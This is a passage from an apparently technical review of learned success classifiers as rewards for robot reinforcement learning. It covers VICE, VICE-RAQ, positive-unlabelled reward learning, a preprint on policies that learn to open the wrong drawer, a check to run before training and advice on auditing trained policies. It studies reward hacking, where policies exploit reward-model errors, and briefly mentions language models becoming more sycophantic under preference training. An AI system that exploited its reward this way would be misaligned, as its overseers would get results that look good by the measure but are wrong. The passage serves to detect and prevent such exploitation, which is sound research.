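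Lin and colleagues' own method takes the preference for false negatives to its limit. It gives a positive reward only if the camera image matches the goal image exactly, which rules out false positives but rejects practically every real success. Learning is still possible because the method uses hindsight, as DISCERN does, and changes the goals of stored examples:

- In 45% of the examples, the new goal is the image that followed the action, so the match is exact and the reward is positive.
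- In another 45%, the new goal is an image from later in the same attempt.
- The remaining 10% keep their original goal.

The software also discards an example marked as a failure if its estimated future reward is higher than a failure could earn, because the example may be a success. Lin and colleagues report results comparable to those of a policy trained with the true positions.

The same reasoning supports a strict threshold, such as the 0.85 in PAKT, when a discriminator gives a yes-or-no reward. But no threshold would have rejected the green object's false score of 1.0.

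### VICE: the policy's own states as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs only examples of success from the user and collects the missing negatives during training. After each round of rollouts, the discriminator trains to separate the success examples from all the states the policy has just visited, and then the policy trains on the new score. If the policy starts to exploit false positives, its rollouts contain many of those states, and the next round of discriminator training lowers their score.

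The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here the network learns $p(s,a)$, an estimate of how likely success is in state $s$ with action $a$, while $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the already known probability that the policy chooses that action. With this form of $D$, the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ simplifies to $\log p - \log \pi$.

Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and the policy chooses the action 5% of the time. Then $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 1.39. If the policy later chooses the same action 80% of the time, $D$ falls to 0.2 and the reward to −1.39, although $p$ is the same. The second term therefore rewards the policy for varying its actions, which makes the policy less likely to settle early on one way of scoring well.

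Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the same success examples and an equal number of states visited by a policy acting at random. The three simulated tasks were steering a point through a maze, making a four-legged robot crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder with an arm. The maze and pushing tasks used camera images. They used 1,000 success examples for the maze, 500 for the crawling robot and 10,000 for the arm. For reference, they also trained a policy on a correct yes-or-no reward.

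Each task had two versions, one requiring success at every step and the other requiring it at least once. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five training runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Success required | Fixed classifier | VICE | Correct yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | At every step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | At least once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
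| Crawling robot | At every step | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Crawling robot | At least once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing arm | At every step | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing arm | At least once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the crawling robot barely got closer to its goal in one version and ended up farther away in the other. In the maze, the difference in results is smaller than the variation between runs. On the other two tasks, training with VICE came closer to the goal than training with the correct reward, because VICE's score can rise before the robot succeeds. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-designed reward that used the cylinder's true position.

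However, the fixed classifier was a weak baseline. Its negatives all came from random movements, so they probably included few near misses. The experiment shows that a classifier trained on such negatives fails, but one trained on hard negatives might have done much better.

The "at least once" version also opens a new way to exploit an uncertain classifier. It combines the estimates for all the steps of an attempt into one probability:

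$$P(\text{success at least once}) = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - p_t)$$

Suppose the arm holds the mug just short of the coaster, and the classifier gives each image a 10% chance of showing success. After 40 steps, the formula gives a $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or 98.5%, chance of success, which is almost what it would give for putting the mug on the coaster. The formula treats each image as an independent chance of success, but all 40 images show the same scene, so if one shows a failure, they all do. VICE can correct this when it next trains the discriminator on those images, whereas a fixed classifier can't.

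### VICE-RAQ: asking about the highest score

VICE needed millions of steps and, for images, thousands of success examples. Singh and colleagues reduced both in VICE-RAQ, the system that pushed a mug onto a coaster. Its policy learns from stored rollouts as well as new ones. The software recalculates the reward for a stored image each time the policy trains on it, so an image once mistaken for success stops earning a high reward after the discriminator has changed. The robot also shows its highest-scoring images to a person, who labels whether they show success.

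A common rule is to label the image about which the classifier is least certain, but VICE-RAQ picks the image with the highest score. If three new images score 0.03, 0.5 and 0.98, the common rule picks the second and VICE-RAQ picks the third. Only a high-scoring image can be a false positive, and the policy is learning to produce high-scoring images. Singh and colleagues tried the uncertainty rule and found that it didn't work very well. It is meant to make the classifier accurate everywhere, which is more than the policy needs. It also uses labeling queries on uncertain images that turn out to be failures, while high-scoring images are more likely to be successes, which are rarer.

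If the person answers yes, VICE-RAQ adds the image to the positives. A "no" answer changes nothing, because every rollout image already counts as a negative. Singh and colleagues also tested a version without VICE, called RAQ, whose classifier learns from both answers but only from the images the person has labelled, about 0.1% of what the robot collects.

They ran all the versions on a real arm with 80 images of success per task and no demonstrations. The tasks included the mug task, draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and putting a book into any free slot on a shelf.

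| Task | Questions asked | Training time (hours) | VICE-RAQ | Questions alone (RAQ) | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push mug onto coaster | 25 | 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape cloth over box | 50 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put book on shelf | 75 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled fewer than one image in 200. On the mug task, VICE failed completely without the questions and succeeded completely with them. On the shelf task, asking questions without using VICE's negatives achieved nothing. It seems that 80 photographs contain too few successes for VICE alone on some tasks, and that a few dozen answers contain too few failures for RAQ alone on others.

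Each percentage comes from ten trials, which don't measure how much the result would vary if the robot learned the task again. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues trained each version five times, VICE-RAQ was also the most reliable. It opened a cabinet door in nearly every trial, while the fixed classifier failed in almost every run. But the fixed classifier succeeded in some runs of a simulated mug task, so fixing the classifier doesn't always lead to exploitation, even without demonstrations.

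The questions have the same weakness as the video clips in the grasping case, because the person sees only the camera image. A gripper placed in front of the camera could fool both the person and the classifier.

### Real successes labelled as failures

VICE labels every state from the rollouts as a failure, which is nearly correct at first but becomes less accurate as the policy improves. In VICE-RAQ, even a state that a person has confirmed as a success stays among the stored rollouts, so the discriminator trains on it as both a success and a failure.

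The effect on the score follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the best possible discriminator, written here with $g$ for the frequency of a state among the goal images and $q$ for its frequency among the rollout images:

$$D = \frac{g}{g+q}$$

Suppose there are ten equally common ways for the mug to stand on the coaster, so $g$ is 0.1 for each. The table shows how the score of each successful state changes as the policy improves, along with two of the possible rewards based on that score.

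| Share of rollout images showing success | $q$ | $D$ | $\log D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.62 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The discriminator's score for a success falls from 0.99 when the policy rarely succeeds to 0.5 once it always succeeds. A yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.85 would stop counting real successes as soon as they made up about 18% of the rollout images.

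The lower score for success matters more because a failure's score can rise to match it. Suppose the mug on the coaster's rim looks enough like success that the network scores it as if $g$ were 0.001. While the policy often leaves the mug there, $q$ is 0.1 and the score is 0.01. Once the policy has learned to avoid the rim, $q$ drops to 0.001 and the score rises to 0.5, the same as for a real success. The policy may then drift back to the rim. Keeping old rollouts among the negatives slows this down, because $q$ then includes past visits.

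The extra term in VICE's formula doesn't solve the problem in VICE-RAQ. A goal photograph comes without an action, so VICE-RAQ samples one from the current policy. The policy's probability for that action then multiplies both $g$ and $q$ and cancels out, which leaves $g/(g+q)$ again.

### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the mistake lies in the labels. A policy's rollouts are a mixture of successes and failures, and nobody has said which is which. They therefore treat the rollouts as unlabelled and train the discriminator with a loss designed for positive and unlabelled examples:

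$$L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{goals}}[-\log D] + \max\left(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{goals}}[-\log(1-D)]\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of successes among the rollout images. The average over the rollouts penalises high scores on all of them, including the successes. The last term subtracts the successes' share of that penalty, estimated from the goal images, which should leave only the penalty for the failures.

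In theory the subtraction can't give a negative result, but it can when the number of images is limited. A deep network could then keep lowering its loss by memorising the goal images. The $\max$ prevents this by setting a floor at $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is zero or a small positive number.

If we ignore the floor, the best discriminator for this loss returns $D = \eta g/q$. In the example with ten successful states, a policy that succeeds in 1% of its images has $\eta = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$, which gives $D = 1$. A policy that always succeeds has $\eta = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, which also gives $D = 1$, so the score of a success no longer falls as the policy improves.

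This result depends on knowing $\eta$, which changes throughout training and which the user can only estimate. If $\eta$ stays at 0.5 while the policy learns to succeed every time, the successes score 0.5 again. If $\eta$ is too high, the loss subtracts too much, and failures that resemble success can score highly. The goal images must also look like the policy's own successes. If they were all taken in the morning, $g$ is about zero for a success in the evening, and so is the score.

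Xu and Denil apply the same loss to exploitation. In this version, an ordinary reward model learns from states that people have scored. A second network then judges whether a new state is similar enough to those for the reward model to be reliable there. The scored states are its positives, and the rollouts are again unlabelled. The final reward is

$$\hat{r}(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

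where $r(s)$ is the reward model's prediction, which must not be negative. If the arm takes up a strange pose that the reward model scores at 0.9, but $D$ is 0.2, the policy receives nothing.

Xu and Denil tested the approach on a standard benchmark and on two robot manipulation tasks with camera images. They report that it greatly improved both adversarial imitation and ordinary reward models. The second network will also reject some real successes, such as a good way of moving the mug that nobody had scored. Given Lin and colleagues' results, it is usually better to accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives, as long as some successes are still rewarded.

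### Penalising uncertainty

Another way to guard against unfamiliar states is to train several discriminators on the same images from different random starting points. They tend to agree on images like those in the training set and to disagree on others. The reward can then be their average score $\bar{D}$ minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$r = \bar{D} - \lambda\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five discriminators all give a familiar image 0.7. For a strange pose, three of them return 0.9 and two return 0.4, so the average is also 0.7. With $\lambda = 1$, the familiar image earns 0.70 and the strange pose only 0.46.

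Unlike VICE, this penalty lowers the reward before the policy has exploited an error, and it doesn't label any success as a failure. But it only works if the discriminators make different mistakes. They share their training images, so if those all came from one camera, all five networks may confidently classify an image as a success when the gripper is hiding the object. The penalty can also discourage the policy from exploring, since every new state is uncertain at first, including some on the way to the goal. Singh and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates to choose better questions for the person instead.

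### Why frozen classifiers often work

Several recent systems succeed with a classifier that stays fixed during training, although the experiments with VICE and VICE-RAQ suggest that such a classifier should fail. SERL, which shares two authors with VICE-RAQ, offers both VICE and a fixed classifier, but it used fixed classifiers in its own tests on routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins. After about half an hour of training for the cable task and under an hour for each direction of the object task, the policies succeeded in all 100 trials. HIL-SERL and PAKT also reached high success rates with classifiers that people had trained beforehand.

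The cable policy in *SERL* probably had more opportunities to find a false positive than the mug policy did, so a shorter search doesn't explain the difference. VICE-RAQ took about 6,200 steps on the mug task, where the fixed classifier had failed. *SERL* sends ten actions per second, so its 31 minutes of training on the cable task could include up to 18,600 steps, minus the time for resets and pauses.

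Hard negatives are a better explanation. The fixed classifier in Fu and colleagues' experiments had only random movements as negatives, while Johannsmeier and Narang staged near misses that a policy was likely to reach. But people can only stage failures they think of, and nobody had thought of the arm movement that fooled the classifier in the green object case.

Demonstrations may close part of this gap. *SERL* started with 20 demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from these and other prior data, which strongly encourages the policy to stay near the operator's movements. If the classifier's images come from similar movements, the policy mostly visits states that the classifier can label correctly. It also doesn't have to search the whole table for a reward, so it is less likely to find a strange pose that the classifier wrongly rewards. Demonstrations alone don't explain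 the results, because policies that imitated 100 demonstrations succeeded only a fifth as often as SERL on the cable task and about 60% as often on the object task.

Human intervention gives further protection in HIL-SERL. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) say that operators take over to stop an unsafe or unproductive action before it causes a failure, and to provide a correct example where the policy needs one. Both uses should also limit exploitation. For example, an operator who sees the arm settle into an odd pose can take over before the policy collects many rewards there. But interventions can't be the whole explanation, since *SERL* reached 100% with demonstrations and no such corrections.

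In HIL-SERL's trials without demonstrations or corrections, the policy never succeeded, but this doesn't show that it exploited the classifier, because a policy that never finds a reward fails too. The system is also hard to compare with VICE-RAQ because its classifier had more positive examples and a pretrained network, while VICE-RAQ used a small network with two convolutional layers. A fair test would start with the same classifier, images and policy, and change only whether the classifier keeps training. It would then repeat the comparison without hard negatives, without demonstrations and without interventions.

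The case for continuing to train the discriminator is stronger when the robot has to practise alone. *Self-Improving Robots* uses VICE instead of a frozen classifier because nobody has to collect the negatives, and because the policy's new states keep being added to them, which makes the classifier harder to exploit. The robot learned both to do a task and to undo it, so it could practise with little supervision. On four real tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, practice raised the success rate by 30 to 70% over imitation alone. But the system also used demonstrations throughout, and the comparison was with imitation, so the results don't show how well a frozen classifier would have done.

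Freezing the discriminator is also riskier when the policy can already produce behavior that the discriminator wrongly rewards. In the simulated drawer task of *CriticHack* (2026), training on ready-made reward models raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. The starting policy already made that error in some attempts, so finding the false reward required no further exploration.

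For the mug, with a person present and 20 demonstrations, a frozen classifier with good hard negatives is a reasonable start. Freezing it keeps the reward stable and avoids training on real successes labelled as failures. The person can periodically check the highest-scoring images, as in VICE-RAQ, and add only confirmed failures to the negatives before retraining. This resembles RAQ, which succeeded in 60% of the mug trials without any demonstrations. A robot that has to explore by itself for hours needs VICE's larger supply of negatives and some way to avoid labelling its real successes as failures.

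## Testing the reward before training and the policy after it

A reward model can do well on held-out images and still train a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low error does not guarantee low *regret*, which is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy.

The guarantee fails if some bad policy stays in situations that are rare in the data. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the model's average error is 0.01. If the bad policy visits only situations that make up 0.5% of the test images, the model could score all of them 1 instead of 0, and these mistakes would add 0.005 to the average error. To rule this out, the data must include every situation the policy can reach, and the average error must be small compared with the rarest situation's share of the data. With 10,000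 equally common situations, the average error must be below 0.00001 to exclude an error of 0.1 in any one of them. A camera can produce far more than 10,000 different images, so no practical test set meets this condition.

A penalty for moving away from the initial policy doesn't remove the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of language-model training with such a penalty. Suppose the initial model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times. The judge that supplies the reward scores bad answers 1 and good ones 0, but their true values are −1 and 0. The judge's mean squared error on the initial model's answers is only 0.004, but training with a weak penalty (a weight of 0.1) raises the share of bad answers to 96%.

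Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified language model that training can be arbitrarily slow even if the reward ranks every pair of answers correctly. This happens when the reward is nearly the same for all the answers the initial model is likely to produce, so training again starts on a plateau. A reward can be too flat for one initial model and work well for another, so a tester has to try it on the policy it will train. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports experiments in which reward models with higher accuracy on a public benchmark tended to improve a language model less.

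Lee and colleagues' simulations showed that accuracy is useful for choosing between reward models for robots, but a model with high accuracy can still make an error that matters a great deal once training starts.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, describes such an error. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed at this task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The initial policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and produced wrong-object failures in another 14.1%.

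The researchers trained copies of this policy on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per training run. They measured outcomes using the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
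| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 points is well within the uncertainty, so training on the true opening raised only the success rate. With either reward model, wrong-object failures rose at least as much as successes. Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward rewards robots for handling the wrong object, and Robometer has the same fault. Their own method for using Robometer, which rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once the model detects success, raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

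The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training. They ran 120 trials with the initial policy and 120 for each of the two training rewards, Robometer and the true opening. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true opening. The gap between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true opening, but the difference between 17.5% and 20.0% is too small to show which reward is better.

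Whether this counts as reward exploitation depends on what the true reward includes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a formal definition, restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), in which exploitation occurs when a substitute reward correlates with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour, but training on the substitute produces a policy with less true reward than the initial one. If the true reward counts only success, the simulated policy gained 10.2 points and did not exploit the substitute. If the true reward also subtracts as much for opening the wrong drawer as it adds for opening the right one, the policy lost 0.7 points.

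*Correlated Proxies* also proves that a suitable penalty for visiting different states from the initial policy guarantees an improvement in the true reward. But if that reward counts only successes, wrong-object failures can also increase even when the guarantee holds.

### How the average hides the failure

Robometer looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts overall, but it barely distinguished successes from wrong-object failures. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure with a probability of 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. When only wrong-object failures were counted, the probability was 0.539.

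The overall figure is a weighted average over the types of failure. The initial policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer. If $A$ is the probability for the remaining failures, then

$$0.850 = 0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times A$$

and $A$ is about 0.91. In most of those remaining failures the arm achieved little, so they are easy to recognise, and there are nearly five times as many of them. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. If it had ranked them all below, the figure would have been 0.93.

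The researchers also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores therefore reflect whether a drawer is opening but don't reliably depend on which drawer the instruction names.

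You can't detect the fault from a rising success rate either, because training turns attempts that achieved little into both successes and wrong-object failures. In a second study, with a different initial policy and cabinet layout, the researchers compared attempts from the same 512 starting points before and after each of five training runs. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

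### Which outcomes become more common

A short derivation shows why this happens. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the rollout $\tau$, $\pi(\tau)$ the probability after training, and $r(\tau)$ the reward. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for leaving the initial policy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

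The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing, so $r(\tau) - \beta\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ has the same value for every rollout. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor that grows with its reward.

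Weak optimisation means that $\beta$ is large, and then $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Let $p_0(c)$ be the initial share of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, $\bar r_c$ its mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean reward of all rollouts. After training, its share is

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

So an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition to explain why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences.

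On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. With $\beta = 2$, the formula raises the share of successes from 17.2% to about 20% and that of wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 16%, while other failures fall from 69% to 64%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common as long as it scores higher than the average attempt, even if opening the right one scores higher still.

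To predict the effect of stronger optimisation, the researchers applied the exact formula to the 512 initial attempts and chose $\beta$ to match the rise in score that training had achieved. The formula predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. The direction of such predictions is more reliable than their size, since for another reward the formula predicted a 33-point rise in successes and training produced a 16-point rise.

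Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction, because a few very high scores then outweigh the mean. Suppose 1% of wrong-object failures score 1 and the rest score 0, while every other attempt scores 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the average factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1.02 for wrong-object failures and 1.65 for the others, so wrong-object failures become rarer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are 221 and 148, so wrong-object failures become more common. This reversal can't happen with a yes-or-no reward such as HIL-SERL's, because the average factor is $1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\bar r_c$, which always increases with the mean reward $\bar r_c$.

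### Attempts that compete with each other

An outcome's mean reward should be compared with the overall mean only if that outcome can replace any other attempt. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the correct cube. The mean reward for stacking the decoy therefore has to be compared with the mean for correct stacks.

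The researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on Robometer.

| Position of the right cube, and decoy colour | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, right cube stacked | Mean score, all attempts | Decoy stacked before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 20% to 69% |
| Second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 18% to 0% |
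| First position, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 18% to 0% |

The first arrangement was the only one in which the decoy outscored the right cube, and the only one in which training made the error more common. Training on true success in the same arrangement eliminated the error. Robometer tends to give higher scores to stacks from the second position, which held the decoy in the first arrangement.

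In all three arrangements the decoy's mean was above the overall mean, so comparing the decoy with all attempts would have given two false alarms. The tester has to know which attempts the policy can replace with which others, which may be hard to tell from a few videos.

### The check before training

*CriticHack* turns the rule into a procedure:

1. Run the initial policy from the starting positions that the final test will use.
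2. Label each attempt as a success, as a failure of a type that matters, or as another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of each named failure type with that of the attempts it competes with. If it is higher, training will probably make that failure more common.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. At 15 seconds per video, labeling 512 takes about two hours and labeling 5,040 takes 21 hours.

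Suppose the initial policy for the mug task makes 200 attempts. The mug ends on the coaster in 20 attempts, with a mean score of 0.9, on the rim in 30, with a mean of 0.6, and elsewhere in 150, with a mean of 0.1. The rim's mean is above the overall mean of 0.255, so training on the raw score should leave the mug on the rim more often, even though the discriminator gives the coaster a higher score. Now suppose the reward is 1 above a strict threshold and 0 otherwise, and that 18 of the 20 successes, 2 of the 30 rim attempts and none of the others pass. The rim's mean is then 0.07, below the overall mean of 0.10, so the check no longer predicts an increase in rim attempts.

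The same scores show whether the reward is too flat to train on. If nearly all 200 attempts get the same score, the policy will learn slowly, as Razin and colleagues found for language models.

The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the preprint's studies that trained the whole policy, and the researchers made seven of these predictions before training. It predicted an increase in five studies and no increase in four, two of which used a reward the researchers had designed to pass the check. The researchers also scored videos of the initial policy on the real robot. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check predicts an increase from real images too.

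### Changing a reward that fails the check

Training for less time reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 at the end. Subtracting Robometer's score for the instruction "open the top drawer" made matters worse, because wrong-object failures then outscored successes in about 80% of pairs.

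The preprint's fix changes the images instead. After each attempt, the software copies the simulator's record of the scene, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores them with the same Robometer. If the arm pulled the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer unmoved. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes hardly changed.

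Training on this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points. Training on the drawer's true opening gave about the same results. In the stacking arrangement where errors had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the new drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the earlier Robometer policies.

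Two further experiments show that putting the objects back is what matters. When the researchers rendered the stacking scenes again without moving anything, the policies still stacked the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts. They also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this rule rejected 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes because the arm had nudged another drawer. Training with it lowered successes from 88 to 25.

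The repair needs a simulator, because nobody can move a real drawer back to its original position in images already recorded. It also helps only with objects that the instruction doesn't name. If the robot leaves a mug on the coaster's rim, the new images would show the same near miss, because the mug is the object it was told to move.

Another option is a small discriminator trained for the task. The researchers trained one on 384 simulator-labelled drawer attempts, including some by policies already trained on learned rewards. In the second drawer study, training on the discriminator's score raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Training on the score from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores gave no further benefit. This direct comparison favours the discriminator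 when suitable failures are available for training, but it covers only one simulated task.

### What the check can miss

The evidence for the check comes from two simulated tasks, one of which the researchers repeated on a robot. The rule also describes the ideal optimum of training that penalises leaving the initial policy. Training in the main experiments limited the size of each update instead of the total distance from the initial policy, and this training can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

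The tester also has to name the important failures in advance. If nobody thinks to list the wrong drawer as a separate failure, those attempts are grouped with the other failures. A failure has no mean score if the initial policy never produces it. One that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has only a 40% chance of appearing in 512 attempts and an 11% chance in 120.

Dandapanthula and colleagues deal with rare failures by changing which examples people label. They take answers from a language model already trained with the faulty judge as its reward, and keep improbable answers more often than probable ones. On a clinical-notes task and a test of agreement with users, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward exploitation, while using labels on the initial model's answers did not. For a robot, the equivalent would be to train a trial policy on the reward, label its attempts and repeat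 the check before the main training run. VICE-RAQ's questions about the highest-scoring images serve a similar purpose during training.

### Auditing the trained policy

The final test needs labels from measurements or people, not from the reward model. On the drawer task, training on Robometer raised the mean Robometer score by 0.137, while training on the true opening raised it by only 0.062. The policy trained on Robometer looks much better by that measure, but it opened the wrong drawer far more often.

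In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend writing detailed success criteria before the test and having someone else apply them. In their example, a robot poured ice into a sink but then tipped the cup over on the table, and two of the three researchers watching called it a failure while the third called it a success. They also recommend alternating between policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. An audit should include the initial policy among them to show what training has changed.

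Automatic success signals need checking even when they are independent of the reward model. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of a benchmark's 200 starting scenes registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The remedy was to exclude those scenes and watch the recording of every claimed success.

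The person labelling the attempts should also watch recordings from a second camera, whose images the reward model never receives. Otherwise, a mug held just above the coaster could fool the person as well as the reward model.

The evaluator should then count outcomes by type. For the mug, the types could be on the coaster, on the rim, held above it, knocked over, and not moved. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a list of yes-or-no questions for a pancake task. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and usually failed when picking it up afterwards. The success rate alone would not have shown which step needed work.

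Some questions should be asked about successful attempts too. On the drawer task, the share of attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, rose by 15.7 points after training on Robometer. Wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, less than that share, because some attempts that opened the wrong drawer also succeeded at the task. Asking "Did the robot move anything else?" would identify these attempts.

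If the robot follows instructions, the audit should change the instruction but keep the scene the same. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a small network that could not process language on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks with written instructions. The network scored at or near the best published results, so a high score on LIBERO doesn't show that a policy uses the instruction.

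The number of trials limits which failures an audit can detect. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one leading team runs 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and test condition. If a failure never appears in 50 trials, its true rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. With 200 trials, that limit falls to 1.5%. Comparing two policies takes more trials. In an early robot test in *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but with 40 trials per policy the difference could have been due to chance.

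An audit also applies only to the conditions it was run in. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed in all eight attempts from the same positions.
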